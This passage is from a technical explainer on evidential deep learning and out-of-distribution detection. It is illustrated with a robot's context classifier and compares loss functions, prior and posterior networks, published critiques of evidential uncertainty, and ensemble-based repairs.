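Sensoy and colleagues were also concerned that a network can assign evidence to the wrong class. A network trained to read digits may learn to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for a zero, but a six can contain the same stroke. If the training data have few such sixes, reducing this evidence may increase the loss on the zeros more than it decreases the loss on the sixes, so the network still assigns those sixes some evidence for zero. That is harmless as long as the evidence for six is larger. But if the network cannot classify the image correctly, Sensoy and colleagues want its total evidence to shrink to zero.

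They therefore add a penalty to the loss. It takes the Dirichlet parameters and resets the correct class's parameter to 1, which leaves only the misleading evidence. The result, α̃, then goes into a comparison with the flat distribution:

L_total = L + λ_t · KL[ D(p | α̃) ‖ D(p | 1, …, 1) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero here when no wrong class has any evidence. The table shows each part for a scan whose correct label is "corridor", with the penalty at full weight.

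| Evidence (corridor, hall) | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.095 |
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.667 |
| (4, 4) | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.809 | 1.355 |
| (0, 4) | 1.389 | 0.040 | 0.809 | 2.238 |

The penalty reverses the order of the two middle rows, so that having no evidence is clearly better than an even split with evidence on both sides. It also remains far better than confident support for the wrong context.

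The weight λ_t is min(1, t/10), where t is the current pass through the training data, so it rises from 0.1 on the first pass to 1 on the tenth. The increase is gradual because the network gets many examples wrong early in training, and a full penalty could drive the evidence for them to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

### What a threshold of 0.8 demands

The formulas give more than one number that could serve as the confidence, and the choice affects how much evidence is needed to reach APPLI's threshold of 0.8 with its four contexts.

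One candidate for the confidence is 1 − u. Since u is 4 / S, this reaches 0.8 when S is 20. The starting values contribute 4 of that, so the network has to output total evidence of 16. Another candidate is the highest expected probability. If all the evidence e supports one context, this probability is (e + 1) / (e + 4), which reaches 0.8 at e = 11.

| Evidence | S | 1 − u | Highest expected probability |
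|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| (11, 0, 0, 0) | 15 | 0.73 | 80% |
| (16, 0, 0, 0) | 20 | 0.80 | 85% |
| (8, 8, 0, 0) | 20 | 0.80 | 45% |

With 1 − u as the confidence, (8, 8, 0, 0) passes as easily as (16, 0, 0, 0), although in the first case the classifier cannot tell two of the contexts apart. If those two were APPLI's A1 and B1, the robot would have to choose between settings for a narrow gap and settings for fast driving in the open, with equal evidence for each. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard names, *vacuity* for uncertainty from a lack of evidence and *dissonance* for uncertainty from conflicting evidence. The number u measures only vacuity.

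The penalty makes an output like (8, 8, 0, 0) unlikely on scans that resemble the training data. For a scan with either of the two labels, the total loss with the penalty at full weight is 3.23 for that output and 0.90 for zero evidence, so training pushes the evidence towards zero. This also raises u in places that are familiar but ambiguous, so a high u doesn't always mean that a scan is unfamiliar. The penalty was never applied to scans from the landing, because the training data included none.

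Thresholding the highest expected probability rules out (8, 8, 0, 0), but it merges the two kinds of uncertainty. A value of 45% can come from that conflict or from evidence of about 1.5 for one context and none for the others. This loss of detail may not matter for a system that falls back in both cases, but it matters more to engineers who want to know whether to record drives in new places. The largest belief, b_k, would be a stricter measure. With four contexts, it reaches 0.8 only if one context has evidence of at least 16, plus another 4 for every unit of evidence for the others.

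All of these requirements grow with the number of contexts, K. In general, 1 − u reaches 0.8 when total evidence is 4K, and the highest expected probability reaches it when evidence for a single context is 4K − 5. With two contexts, as for the hospital robot, these figures would be 8 and 3. The version of APPLI that learned only from type A interventions also had two contexts, so under 1 − u its threshold of 0.8 nominally called for half as much evidence as the four-context version's. Chen and colleagues find this dependence hard to justify. In their example with 100 classes, evidence of 100 for one class and none for any other gives an expected probability of only about 50%. They propose α_k = e_k + λ, where engineers choose λ to suit the task. With four contexts, setting λ to 0.1 would lower the total evidence needed for 1 − u to reach 0.8 from 16 to 1.6.

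#### Which number did APPLI use?

Wang and colleagues define their confidence, u, as greater than 0 and at most 1, and Xiao and colleagues repeat this range in the later journal article. In the original method, K / S has the same letter and range. Taken literally, the rule would select learned settings when S was 5 or less, which would mean the classifier had almost no support for any context. The physical trials make it very unlikely that the robot worked this way. It got through the places where the default had failed, and the classifier should have had plenty of evidence there because it had trained on those places.

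The confidence could still be 1 − u, the highest expected probability or perhaps another measure. Neither paper gives a formula. Sensoy's demonstration code for the original method is public, in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, but the project page by Xiao, Warnell and colleagues, *Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL)*, has only a paper and a video for APPLI. The published material therefore does not show whether the robot would have returned to its default settings after a scan with evidence (8, 8, 0, 0).

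#### The same threshold with different training

A confidence of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, even with an agreed formula, because training determines how much evidence a network typically outputs. Chen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without the penalty. With ten classes, 1 − u reaches 0.8 when the total evidence is 40.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
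|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Average evidence for wrong classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Average evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Detection score for unfamiliar images | 82.3 | 84.5 |

An unfamiliar image with the average amount of evidence would fail the 0.8 test if the network had trained with the penalty, and pass it easily if the network had trained without it. The network without the penalty still has the better detection score. Such scores usually measure how well a number ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, whatever the cut-off. A robot has to use a single cut-off, and copying 0.8 from one network to another could make a cautious system almost never fall back.

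### The tests of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues first illustrated the method by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary softmax network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, with quite high probabilities. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

They then ran two larger tests with unfamiliar images. In one, a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters. In the other, a network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) received images from the other five (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer). Every prediction on these images was bound to be wrong, so a good method should have been uncertain about all of them. The comparison included a softmax network, an ensemble and several approximations to Bayesian networks.

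The evidential network lost little or no accuracy on familiar images. It scored 99.3% on digits, where the others ranged from 99.1% to 99.5%, and 83% on the five photograph classes, where they ranged from 76% to 84%. On both unfamiliar sets, it came much closer to maximum uncertainty than any competitor. It also assigned high uncertainty to its mistakes when the researchers altered images slightly to fool the networks. The dropout network, one of the Bayesian approximations, was more accurate on the altered digits but remained confident when it was wrong.

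These results were a large advance at the time, and they explain why a robotics group would pick the method two years later. But they support a threshold on u only indirectly. The other methods have no u, so Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by the entropy of its expected probabilities, which rises with conflict as well as with lack of evidence. The tests therefore show that the evidential network spread its probabilities widely on letters, but not how many letters would have passed a given limit on u.

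They did apply a limit on u to familiar images, and accuracy on the remaining images rose to 100% as they tightened it. This is encouraging for catching ordinary mistakes, but the plot doesn't show how many images remained, and a system can reach perfect accuracy by classifying very few.

### Prior networks

Sensoy and colleagues trained only on familiar images and relied on the loss to keep evidence low elsewhere. Malinin and Gales took a more direct route in the same year. Their *prior network* also outputs Dirichlet parameters, but it trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs too, with an explicit target for each kind:

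L = E_familiar[ KL( D(p | α̂) ‖ D(p | α) ) ] + E_unfamiliar[ KL( D(p | 1, …, 1) ‖ D(p | α) ) ]

For a familiar input, the target α̂ is a sharp distribution concentrated on the correct class. The engineers set its sharpness by fixing the sum of its parameters. They give the other classes a small share of that sum because assigning all of it to one class makes optimisation difficult. For an unfamiliar input, the target is flat. The hospital robot's engineers would train the network on corridor scans with the sharp target and on stairwell and loading-dock scans, for example, with the flat one.

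Malinin and Gales measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (guessing gives 50%). They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and scored uncertainty by the network's highest class probability. The prior network reached 98.1% on photographs of house numbers and 94.3% on a varied set of object photographs, compared with 90.1% and 87.5% for an ordinary network.

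Another of their experiments compared entropy with a measure of the Dirichlet's spread. They added strong random noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, so that even familiar digits became hard to read. With the noise, the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities separated digits from unfamiliar characters 58.4% of the time, down from 98.8% without it. The spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution still separated them 99.8% of the time. When familiar inputs are ambiguous, as they often are for a robot in a cluttered building, how even the probabilities are reveals little about whether an input is familiar, and the concentration of the Dirichlet distribution becomes much more useful.

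The unfamiliar examples are hard to find. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue in *Posterior Network* that engineers often have none, and that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. They trained a prior network on digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar examples. On a detection score where 100 is perfect, it got 100 for other pictures of clothing and 78 for Japanese characters. The score for the characters fell to 9 when their pixel values were left on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of being shrunk to the usual 0 to 1, so the network was generally more certain about these extreme inputs than about real digits.

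APPLI's full demonstration included recordings of ordinary places, which could have served as training examples with a flat target. Using them this way, instead of as extra contexts, might have reduced missed fallbacks in ordinary places. It would have helped less in places unlike either group, for the same reason that adding a class for stairwells does little for loading docks.

### Posterior networks

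Charpentier and colleagues also object that a prior network has no limit on the total evidence it assigns across all possible inputs, which can far exceed the number of training examples. Their *posterior network* limits this total by again treating evidence as a count.

It works in two stages. An encoder network first compresses the input into a short list of numbers, z, which is a position in a low-dimensional *latent space*. A second component then estimates, for each class, how densely the training examples of that class fill the space around z. The evidence is

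e_k = N_k · P(z | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k and P(z | k) is the estimated density. As before, α_k = e_k + 1. A density must integrate to 1 over the whole space, so the evidence for class k integrates to exactly N_k. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the evidence around known examples leaves less for everywhere else, and the network can learn this without any unfamiliar examples.

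Suppose the hospital robot has 1,000 scans of each context. The densities below are invented.

| Place | Density (corridor, hall) | Evidence | u | Expected probability of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | (0.05, 0) | (50, 0) | 0.04 | 98% |
| Corridor widening into a hall | (0.02, 0.02) | (20, 20) | 0.05 | 50% |
| Landing | (0.001, 0.0005) | (1, 0.5) | 0.57 | 57% |

Here u distinguishes the ambiguous place from the unfamiliar one, because the densities depend on how many similar scans the robot has seen, not on whether their labels agree.

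In the digit experiment, the posterior network scored 97 for clothing, 95 for Japanese characters and 100 for the same characters on the wrong pixel scale. Only the prior network that had already trained on clothing scored higher on clothing. As Charpentier and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, the posterior network's confidence fell more than that of the other methods.

The comparison with prior networks on CIFAR-10 is less fair than it looks. Charpentier and colleagues gave the prior networks random noise as their unfamiliar examples, and with the larger of two architectures these networks classified only 27% and 65% of familiar images correctly, against 85% for the posterior network. The prior network that Malinin and Gales trained classified more than 91% correctly. Poor detection by such weak classifiers mostly shows how much prior networks depend on good unfamiliar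 examples. A similar problem affects Charpentier and colleagues' test of removing the density estimate. On tabular data with 49 measurements per case, detection of two left-out classes fell from 89 to 31, but accuracy on the familiar classes also fell, from 98% to 55%.

The names of these methods do not divide them neatly. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, uses "prior networks" for a broad family, some of which train without unfamiliar examples. Gao and colleagues consider it reasonable to count evidential deep learning among the posterior networks, since its Dirichlet distribution already includes the evidence. When choosing a confidence measure, it is more useful to know what keeps the evidence low in a new place. Evidence is low in a prior network when the input resembles the unfamiliar examples from training, while a posterior network limits it through the budget. The method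 that APPLI used has neither safeguard, so its evidence in a new place depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned from familiar inputs.

The budget also has a limitation, because it applies to positions in the latent space and not to the scans themselves. If the encoder keeps only the features that separate corridors from halls, it may place the landing among the corridors, where density is high. The landing would then receive as much evidence as a real corridor. Charpentier and colleagues derive the network's good behaviour for a fixed encoder, and with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, their detection score for house numbers ranged from 58 to 78 across four encoder designs.

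## Does evidential uncertainty show what a network does not know?

Suppose the hospital robot's engineers have recorded 20,000 scans of corridors and only 20 of halls. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher in halls and should fall as the engineers record more scans there. Between 2022 and 2024, several researchers worked out what the usual training losses reward and found that evidential uncertainty, u, need not behave this way, even though its formula treats evidence like a count of examples.

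### Early objections

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman began the criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). According to a review by Shen, Ryu and colleagues, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Bengs and colleagues set two requirements. The uncertainty in a network's Dirichlet distribution should fall steadily as the training data grow, and with unlimited data the distribution should shrink to a single point. They examined the loss of posterior networks, which combines an error term with a reward for spread-out distributions, weighted by a number λ. If λ is zero, the loss is lowest when the distribution is a single point, however few examples there are, so the uncertainty cannot fall as data are added. If λ is too large, the distribution never shrinks to a point. They also claimed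 that a λ too close to zero prevents the steady fall.

Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of both claims about positive λ wrongly give a single-point distribution an entropy of 0 instead of minus infinity. With two classes, 0 is the entropy of the flat distribution, so the error gives perfect knowledge the same score as complete ignorance. With the correct value, the claim about small λ no longer holds. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, because the distribution does not shrink to a point for any λ above zero.

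In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that a better loss would be very hard to find. Some losses reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities, but virtually none do the same for distributions over probabilities. For example, with two contexts, "corridor" and "hall", Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1) and (51, 51) both have a mean of 50%, so either would generate half "corridor" labels and half "hall" labels. A loss that depends on one label at a time therefore cannot favour the right distribution. Shen and colleagues reply that this obstacle affects learning from labels, and that engineers can avoid it by constructing a target distribution another way.

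*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an evidential network against a *reference distribution*. This is the spread of predictions that many ordinary classifiers would give for the same input if each were trained on a different training set of the same size. It shows how much the prediction depends on which data the engineers happened to collect. An evidential network should output a similar spread.

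The test used simulated data with two classes, where the probability of one class rose from 50% to 90% and then fell back. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, and the reference distribution came from 100 retrained classifiers. An evidential network whose loss did not reward spread produced distributions over the class probabilities with almost no spread. Adding the reward widened these distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. The mismatch was much the same for values of λ from 0 to 0.5.

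Jürgens and colleagues explain that λ in effect sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples, and this budget is not based on how much uncertainty the data justify. They prove only that some values of λ give the wrong spread. They do not treat the reference as the truth, because it depends on the type of classifier. The reference would also be too narrow wherever all the retrained classifiers made the same mistake.

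### A fixed target

Shen and colleagues went further and derived exactly what many evidential networks would learn under ideal conditions. The losses they cover can take the form

L = E[ −log p_y ] + λ · KL[ D(p | α) ‖ D(p | α₀) ],

where p comes from the network's Dirichlet distribution, p_y is the probability that p gives to the correct class, and α₀ holds the starting values, normally 1 for each class. Posterior networks use this loss, as does a method called belief matching. A later version of prior networks uses an equivalent loss on familiar inputs.

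Apart from constants, minimising L means bringing the network's distribution close to a target. For one example, the target is the starting Dirichlet with ν = 1/λ added to the parameter of the correct class. Its log density contains the term ν · log p_y. If identical inputs have different labels, this term averages to ν · Σ η_k log p_k, where η_k is the true frequency of label k. The result is the log density of another Dirichlet distribution, apart from a constant, so the ideal parameters are

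α*(x) = α₀ + ν · η(x).

With four contexts and ν = 100, the parameters add up to 4 + 100 = 104, because the label frequencies add up to 1, and u is 4/104, or about 0.04. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so u would be 0.04 with a thousand examples or a million. The target parameters for each example also add up to 104, so the problem also arises with finite data.

| ν | Sum of parameters | u | 1 − u |
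|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 10,004 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

If a robot used 1 − u as its confidence, with APPLI's threshold of 0.8, an ideal network trained with ν = 10 would make it fall back to its default behaviour everywhere it had trained, but one trained with ν = 100 would never make it fall back there. The two robots would have had the same experience and would differ only in the training setting ν.

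The formula also gives the same u to clear and ambiguous inputs. When half the labels are "corridor" and half are "hall", the ideal parameters are (51, 51, 1, 1), which again sum to 104. An ideal u would therefore not distinguish between familiar inputs. Real networks do not fit their targets perfectly, so u varies in practice, but nothing in the loss makes this variation depend on the amount of data.

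This matters for a system like APPLI, where each context comes from one short recording. A context with a few seconds of data would have the same target as one with several minutes.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also changes with the training setting ν, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be a property of the data. If there are two contexts and a scan always has the label "corridor", its aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but the average entropy under the ideal Dirichlet distribution is 0.36 bits when ν is 10 and 0.07 bits when ν is 100.

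The theorem gives no target for unfamiliar inputs. The loss is an average over training inputs, so an input far from all of them does not affect it, and two networks with the same loss can output very different evidence for that input. Prior networks are a partial exception because they also train on unfamiliar examples.

### The original loss

Shen and colleagues include the 2018 method of Sensoy and colleagues among the losses they unify, with squared error in place of the logarithm. However, they write its penalty as if it applied to the evidence for every class. The original penalty, which Chen and colleagues state correctly, leaves out the evidence for the correct class, so strictly the theorem does not cover this loss.

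Even under the actual loss, the ideal u is 0 for a scan that always has the label "corridor", even if the network has seen only one such scan. More corridor evidence lowers both the error and the variance and never triggers the penalty, so the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows. In practice, the evidence stops growing when training ends or when the network cannot raise it further without making other predictions worse.

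When half of a place's labels are "corridor" and half are "hall", the penalty limits the evidence. With two contexts and the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at evidence of about 0.12 for each context, which gives a u of 0.89. The robot would treat the place as almost completely unfamiliar, and more scans with the same split of labels would not change that.

Jürgens and colleagues illustrated this unlimited growth in a second simulation, in which they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples using a logarithmic loss without the reward for spread. The Dirichlet parameters were still increasing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the amount of evidence depended on when the researchers stopped training.

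### Experiments on data and settings

Shen and colleagues checked their theorem by training networks on different amounts of data. They tested belief matching, posterior networks, a later version of posterior networks with a single density estimate, and the later version of prior networks. As the training set grew, accuracy improved, but the epistemic uncertainty for new test images from the same distribution stayed almost constant. They did not test the original 2018 loss.

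They then trained on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. A smaller λ always improved the detection of unfamiliar images. At 0.0001, their default and the best setting for detection, the ideal evidence for a photograph was 10,000. The training set had only about 4,000 photographs of each class, so the evidence was meaningless as a count.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are better understood as *energy-based detectors*. Such a detector computes an energy from a classifier's raw scores, which is trained to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. In an evidential network, the matching energy is −log S, where S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. With four contexts and ν = 100, the target energy is −4.6 for a familiar input, while a flat distribution has an energy of −1.4. Since u is K/S, ranking inputs by u gives the same order as ranking them by energy.

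If this account is right, the Dirichlet distribution should not be essential during training. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of fixed targets. The targets were ν + 1 for the correct class and 1 for the others. Networks trained this way detected unfamiliar images about as well as before.

In a smaller experiment on simulated points in a plane, belief matching could not separate the training region from unfamiliar regions, although it was one of the best methods on photographs. Its success on photographs may come from how image networks respond to unfamiliar pictures, and a robot's classifier for laser scans may not respond the same way.

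The additions meant to control evidence on unfamiliar inputs did not reliably help with photographs either. The later prior networks trained on examples of unfamiliar images, but how well they detected such images depended on the network design. Detection improved when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a common component. A posterior network with a two-dimensional latent space correctly gave high uncertainty to empty regions of that space, but its encoder placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, so the network could not tell them apart.

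### When training collapses

Evidence can also become useless because training fails. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained evidential classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. They used the squared-error loss with a penalty on the evidence for all classes. Training was stable when they increased the penalty gradually. Without the gradual increase, accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing, and the average sum of the Dirichlet parameters rose to about 10 million.

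They explain that the network lowered its loss by raising the evidence for every class equally. This would reduce the variance term, but the penalty should have discouraged it, so the explanation seems incomplete. Sensoy and colleagues had increased the penalty's weight gradually to prevent the opposite problem, evidence of zero.

In the collapsed network, u is about 100 divided by 10 million, or 0.00001. A threshold on 1 − u would accept every input, although the network cannot distinguish the classes. A threshold on the highest expected probability would reject every input, since each class gets 1%.

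A standard calibration score, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, did not reveal the failure. Lower scores are better, and the collapsed network scored 0.0025 while the successful one scored 0.075. A network that has 1% confidence and is right 1% of the time is well calibrated, even though its predictions are useless to a robot.

Smaller differences in design also affect how often a network is confidently wrong. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared six evidential variants, using the highest expected probability as the confidence. On CIFAR-100, 5.3% of the best variant's wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 18.2% of the worst variant's. The worst variant, which computed evidence with an exponential function, was the best on photographs of skin lesions. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best variant on one benchmark will suit another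 kind of data.

### Detection needs only a ranking

Evidential networks can still be useful detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs tend to get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, so the uncertainty does not have to equal the network's actual ignorance. Shen and colleagues also accept these methods as efficient detectors.

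Their results support this. The table gives detection scores (AUROC) for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the expected probabilities minus the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Other object photographs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 96.2% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 98.7% |
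| Belief matching | 97.5% | 93.6% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| Posterior network | 94.4% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| Later prior network | 72.6% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

The original method did well, even though its u cannot soundly be interpreted as a lack of knowledge. But results can depend heavily on the choice of measure. The later version of posterior networks scored only 17.8% on house numbers with this measure, which means its certainty was usually higher for the house numbers than for the photographs. The same method scored 67.0% when Shen and colleagues used the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself.

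Another defence is that researchers can change the loss. Chen and colleagues removed the variance term and the penalty, and let engineers choose the starting value of the Dirichlet parameters. Their detection score on CIFAR-10 was 85.5, compared with 82.3 for the original method. They found that the penalty can still be worth keeping when test inputs are noisy, as a robot's sensor readings may well be.

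This revision improves the ranking, but evidence still does not measure the network's experience. The new loss is the squared distance between the label and the expected probabilities, so the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows without limit if a scan always has the same label. On average, the revised network gave unfamiliar images total evidence of 302, compared with 830 for the correct class on familiar images.

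A good ranking may be enough for a robot that only has to decide when to fall back, if its engineers can find a suitable threshold, but not if they want to use u to decide whether 20 hall scans are too few.

### Repairs and their costs

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single trained network. One network cannot show how much its predictions would change if it were trained on different data, so the loss must use an artificial target. Several fixes therefore require extra networks or extra predictions. This partly defeats the purpose of using evidential deep learning in a system like APPLI, whose designers chose it to save memory and computing time.

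| Repair | Networks to train | Predictions per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling bootstrapped models | 101 | 1 |
| Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to an ensemble | 50 | 50 |
| Credal classifier | 2 or more | One per network |
| Interval classifier | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict check | None beyond the original | One per altered copy |

#### Distilling bootstrapped models

Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on each of 100 random subsets of the training data, each with 80% of the examples. They then used *distillation*, training a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the 100 predictions for each training image. This makes the network's target depend on the amount of data, because classifiers trained on different subsets agree more closely as the subsets grow. In their experiment, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily with more training data.

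Detection scores on CIFAR-10 were 97.2% for house numbers, 94.4% for clothing, 89.6% for other object photographs and 98.2% for corrupted images. The improvement over belief matching was at most about two percentage points, and there was none for house numbers or corrupted images. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. Detection improved with more bootstrapped models, particularly on CIFAR-100, so training fewer models to save compute would lose some of the benefit.

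Distillation solves the problem more convincingly for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The distilled network learns from the 100 classifiers' predictions on training images only, so the loss still sets no target for other inputs. Even an exact copy of the ensemble would help with unfamiliar inputs only if the classifiers disagreed about them.

#### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to an ensemble

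Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki avoid evidential training altogether. They train 50 ordinary classifiers from different random starting points and, for each new input, choose a Dirichlet distribution that matches the mean and variance of the 50 predictions. If a class has mean probability μ and variance σ², its estimate of the sum of the parameters is

S = μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1,

and they average these estimates over the classes.

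Suppose the hospital robot's classifiers give "corridor" an average probability of 80%. If the standard deviation across classifiers is 10 percentage points, S is 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15, and the parameters are (12, 3). If it is 20 points, S is 3, and the parameters are (2.4, 0.6). More disagreement between the classifiers gives a wider distribution, without requiring a special training loss that might collapse.

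They tested the method on skin-lesion photographs in seven classes. For each method, they set a limit on the total variance of the Dirichlet distribution, aiming for a 10% error rate among the images the classifier kept, and then applied that limit to 1,002 test images.

| Method | Accuracy on all images | Images kept | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 classifiers | 79.7% | 701 | 89.9% |
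| Evidential, exponential evidence | 75.2% | 559 | 91.4% |
| Evidential, logarithmic loss | 76.1% | 634 | 91.3% |

The fitted distribution kept more images but made more mistakes on them, 71 compared with 48 and 55 for the evidential networks. Part of its advantage comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy before any abstention. The comparison omits the simplest use of the same 50 classifiers, which would be to average their softmax probabilities without the Dirichlet step.

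A single training run can also be misleading. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical data set, the share of images that each could keep at 10% error ranged from 56% to 69%. This range is almost as wide as the gap between the methods in the table. They tested only on images from the same distribution as the training data, so their results do not show whether the fitted distribution would detect an unfamiliar place.

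#### Credal and interval classifiers

In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) replace a single prediction with a set of predictions. For their credal classifier, they train several posterior networks from different random starting points and form the set from every weighted average of the networks' predicted probabilities. The highest entropy in this set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference is the epistemic uncertainty.

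For example, if one network predicts corridor with 90% probability and another predicts hall with 90%, the set includes an even split between the two. The highest entropy in the set is then 1 bit and the lowest is 0.47, and the difference of 0.53 bits counts as epistemic uncertainty. When total uncertainty is too high, the classifier abstains and reports which kind of uncertainty is larger. Engineers could use this to decide whether to record more drives in a place or accept that the place's label is ambiguous.

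The abstention rule has a serious limitation for systems with few contexts. To save computation, it uses an upper bound on total uncertainty, which equals the highest entropy among the networks plus the base-2 logarithm of their number. As Caprio and colleagues note, this bound always reaches the maximum when there are at least as many networks as classes. The method needs at least two networks, so the hospital robot, with two contexts, would always fall back. With four contexts, it could use at most three networks. Calculating the total uncertainty exactly would avoid the problem and would be easy with two contexts.

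If the classifier does not abstain, it returns the smallest set of labels whose probability is high enough under every prediction. A robot that receives the set {corridor, hall} still has to choose one group of settings, though Caprio and colleagues also describe a version that returns a single label.

The interval classifier needs only one network, which saves computation. It lets the score of each class increase by any factor up to 1 + d and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. With predicted probabilities of 80% and 20% and d = 1, the probability of corridor can lie anywhere from 67% to 89%. But if d is a fixed number, the width of the range depends only on d and the predicted probabilities, so engineers would again be choosing how much uncertainty to report.

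Caprio and colleagues tested both classifiers on digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with several sets of unfamiliar images. They report competitive accuracy and state-of-the-art detection of the unfamiliar images. The credal version gave stable uncertainty estimates with only a small ensemble.

#### Checking for conflict between altered copies

An *adversarial input* is an input altered slightly to mislead a model. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, show that such changes can hide that an input is unfamiliar. They gave a network trained on digits a picture of clothing, which they altered more and more strongly. The evidence rose until the network classified the picture as familiar.

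The defence works with an already trained evidential network. It makes several copies of the input, altered in ways that should not affect the correct label, and runs the network on each. It then measures how much each class's parameter varies between copies and how often a single copy has strong evidence for competing classes. If these measures show conflict, it reduces the total evidence.

Suppose two copies of a scan give parameters of (11, 1) and (1, 11). Each class then has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 5. The ratio of standard deviation to average is 0.83, so the defence would lower the evidence. If both copies gave (11, 1), the ratio would be 0.

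Barker and colleagues report that the defence reduced coverage, the share of inputs the network accepts, by up to about 55% on unfamiliar data and up to about 90% on adversarial data, with little loss on familiar data. Lower coverage on unfamiliar and adversarial data means fewer missed fallbacks, but these figures are the best cases across several data sets and attacks. Each decision also takes several predictions instead of one, which may be practical for a small laser-scan classifier.

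The defence depends on the network giving different answers for slightly altered copies of the scan. If the walls make the network mistake the landing for a corridor, it may make the same mistake on every copy.

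## Which other signals show that a situation differs from the training data?

Engineers can also get a confidence measure from an ordinary softmax classifier, without evidential training. Some signals use only the classifier's outputs, while others compare the input with the training data. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these signals. The table shows what each signal requires with ten ensemble members and 100 dropout passes, as in that benchmark.

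| Signal | Networks to train | Passes per decision | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Energy | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Ensemble disagreement | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | 100 | Dropout during training |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 1 | Context averages and a covariance matrix |
| Density or one-class model | 1 | 1 | A separate model of the inputs |

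### Scores from the logits

Li and colleagues found that the highest softmax probability also fails to flag unfamiliar inputs in language tasks. They tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted over 95% of pairs from the SNLI data set and over 92% from QNLI. Accepting SNLI pairs may do little harm because the task is the same, but the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which the model had not learned to do.

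The *energy* score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logit pairs (104, 100), (4, 0) and (−6, −10) all give a softmax probability of 98%, but their energies are −104.0, −4.0 and 6.0. A higher energy is taken as a sign that the input is less familiar. However, ordinary training rewards only the gaps between logits, so nothing forces their overall level to drop on unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests of image classifiers, energy was one of the logit scores that let most unfamiliar images through.

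### Disagreement between predictions

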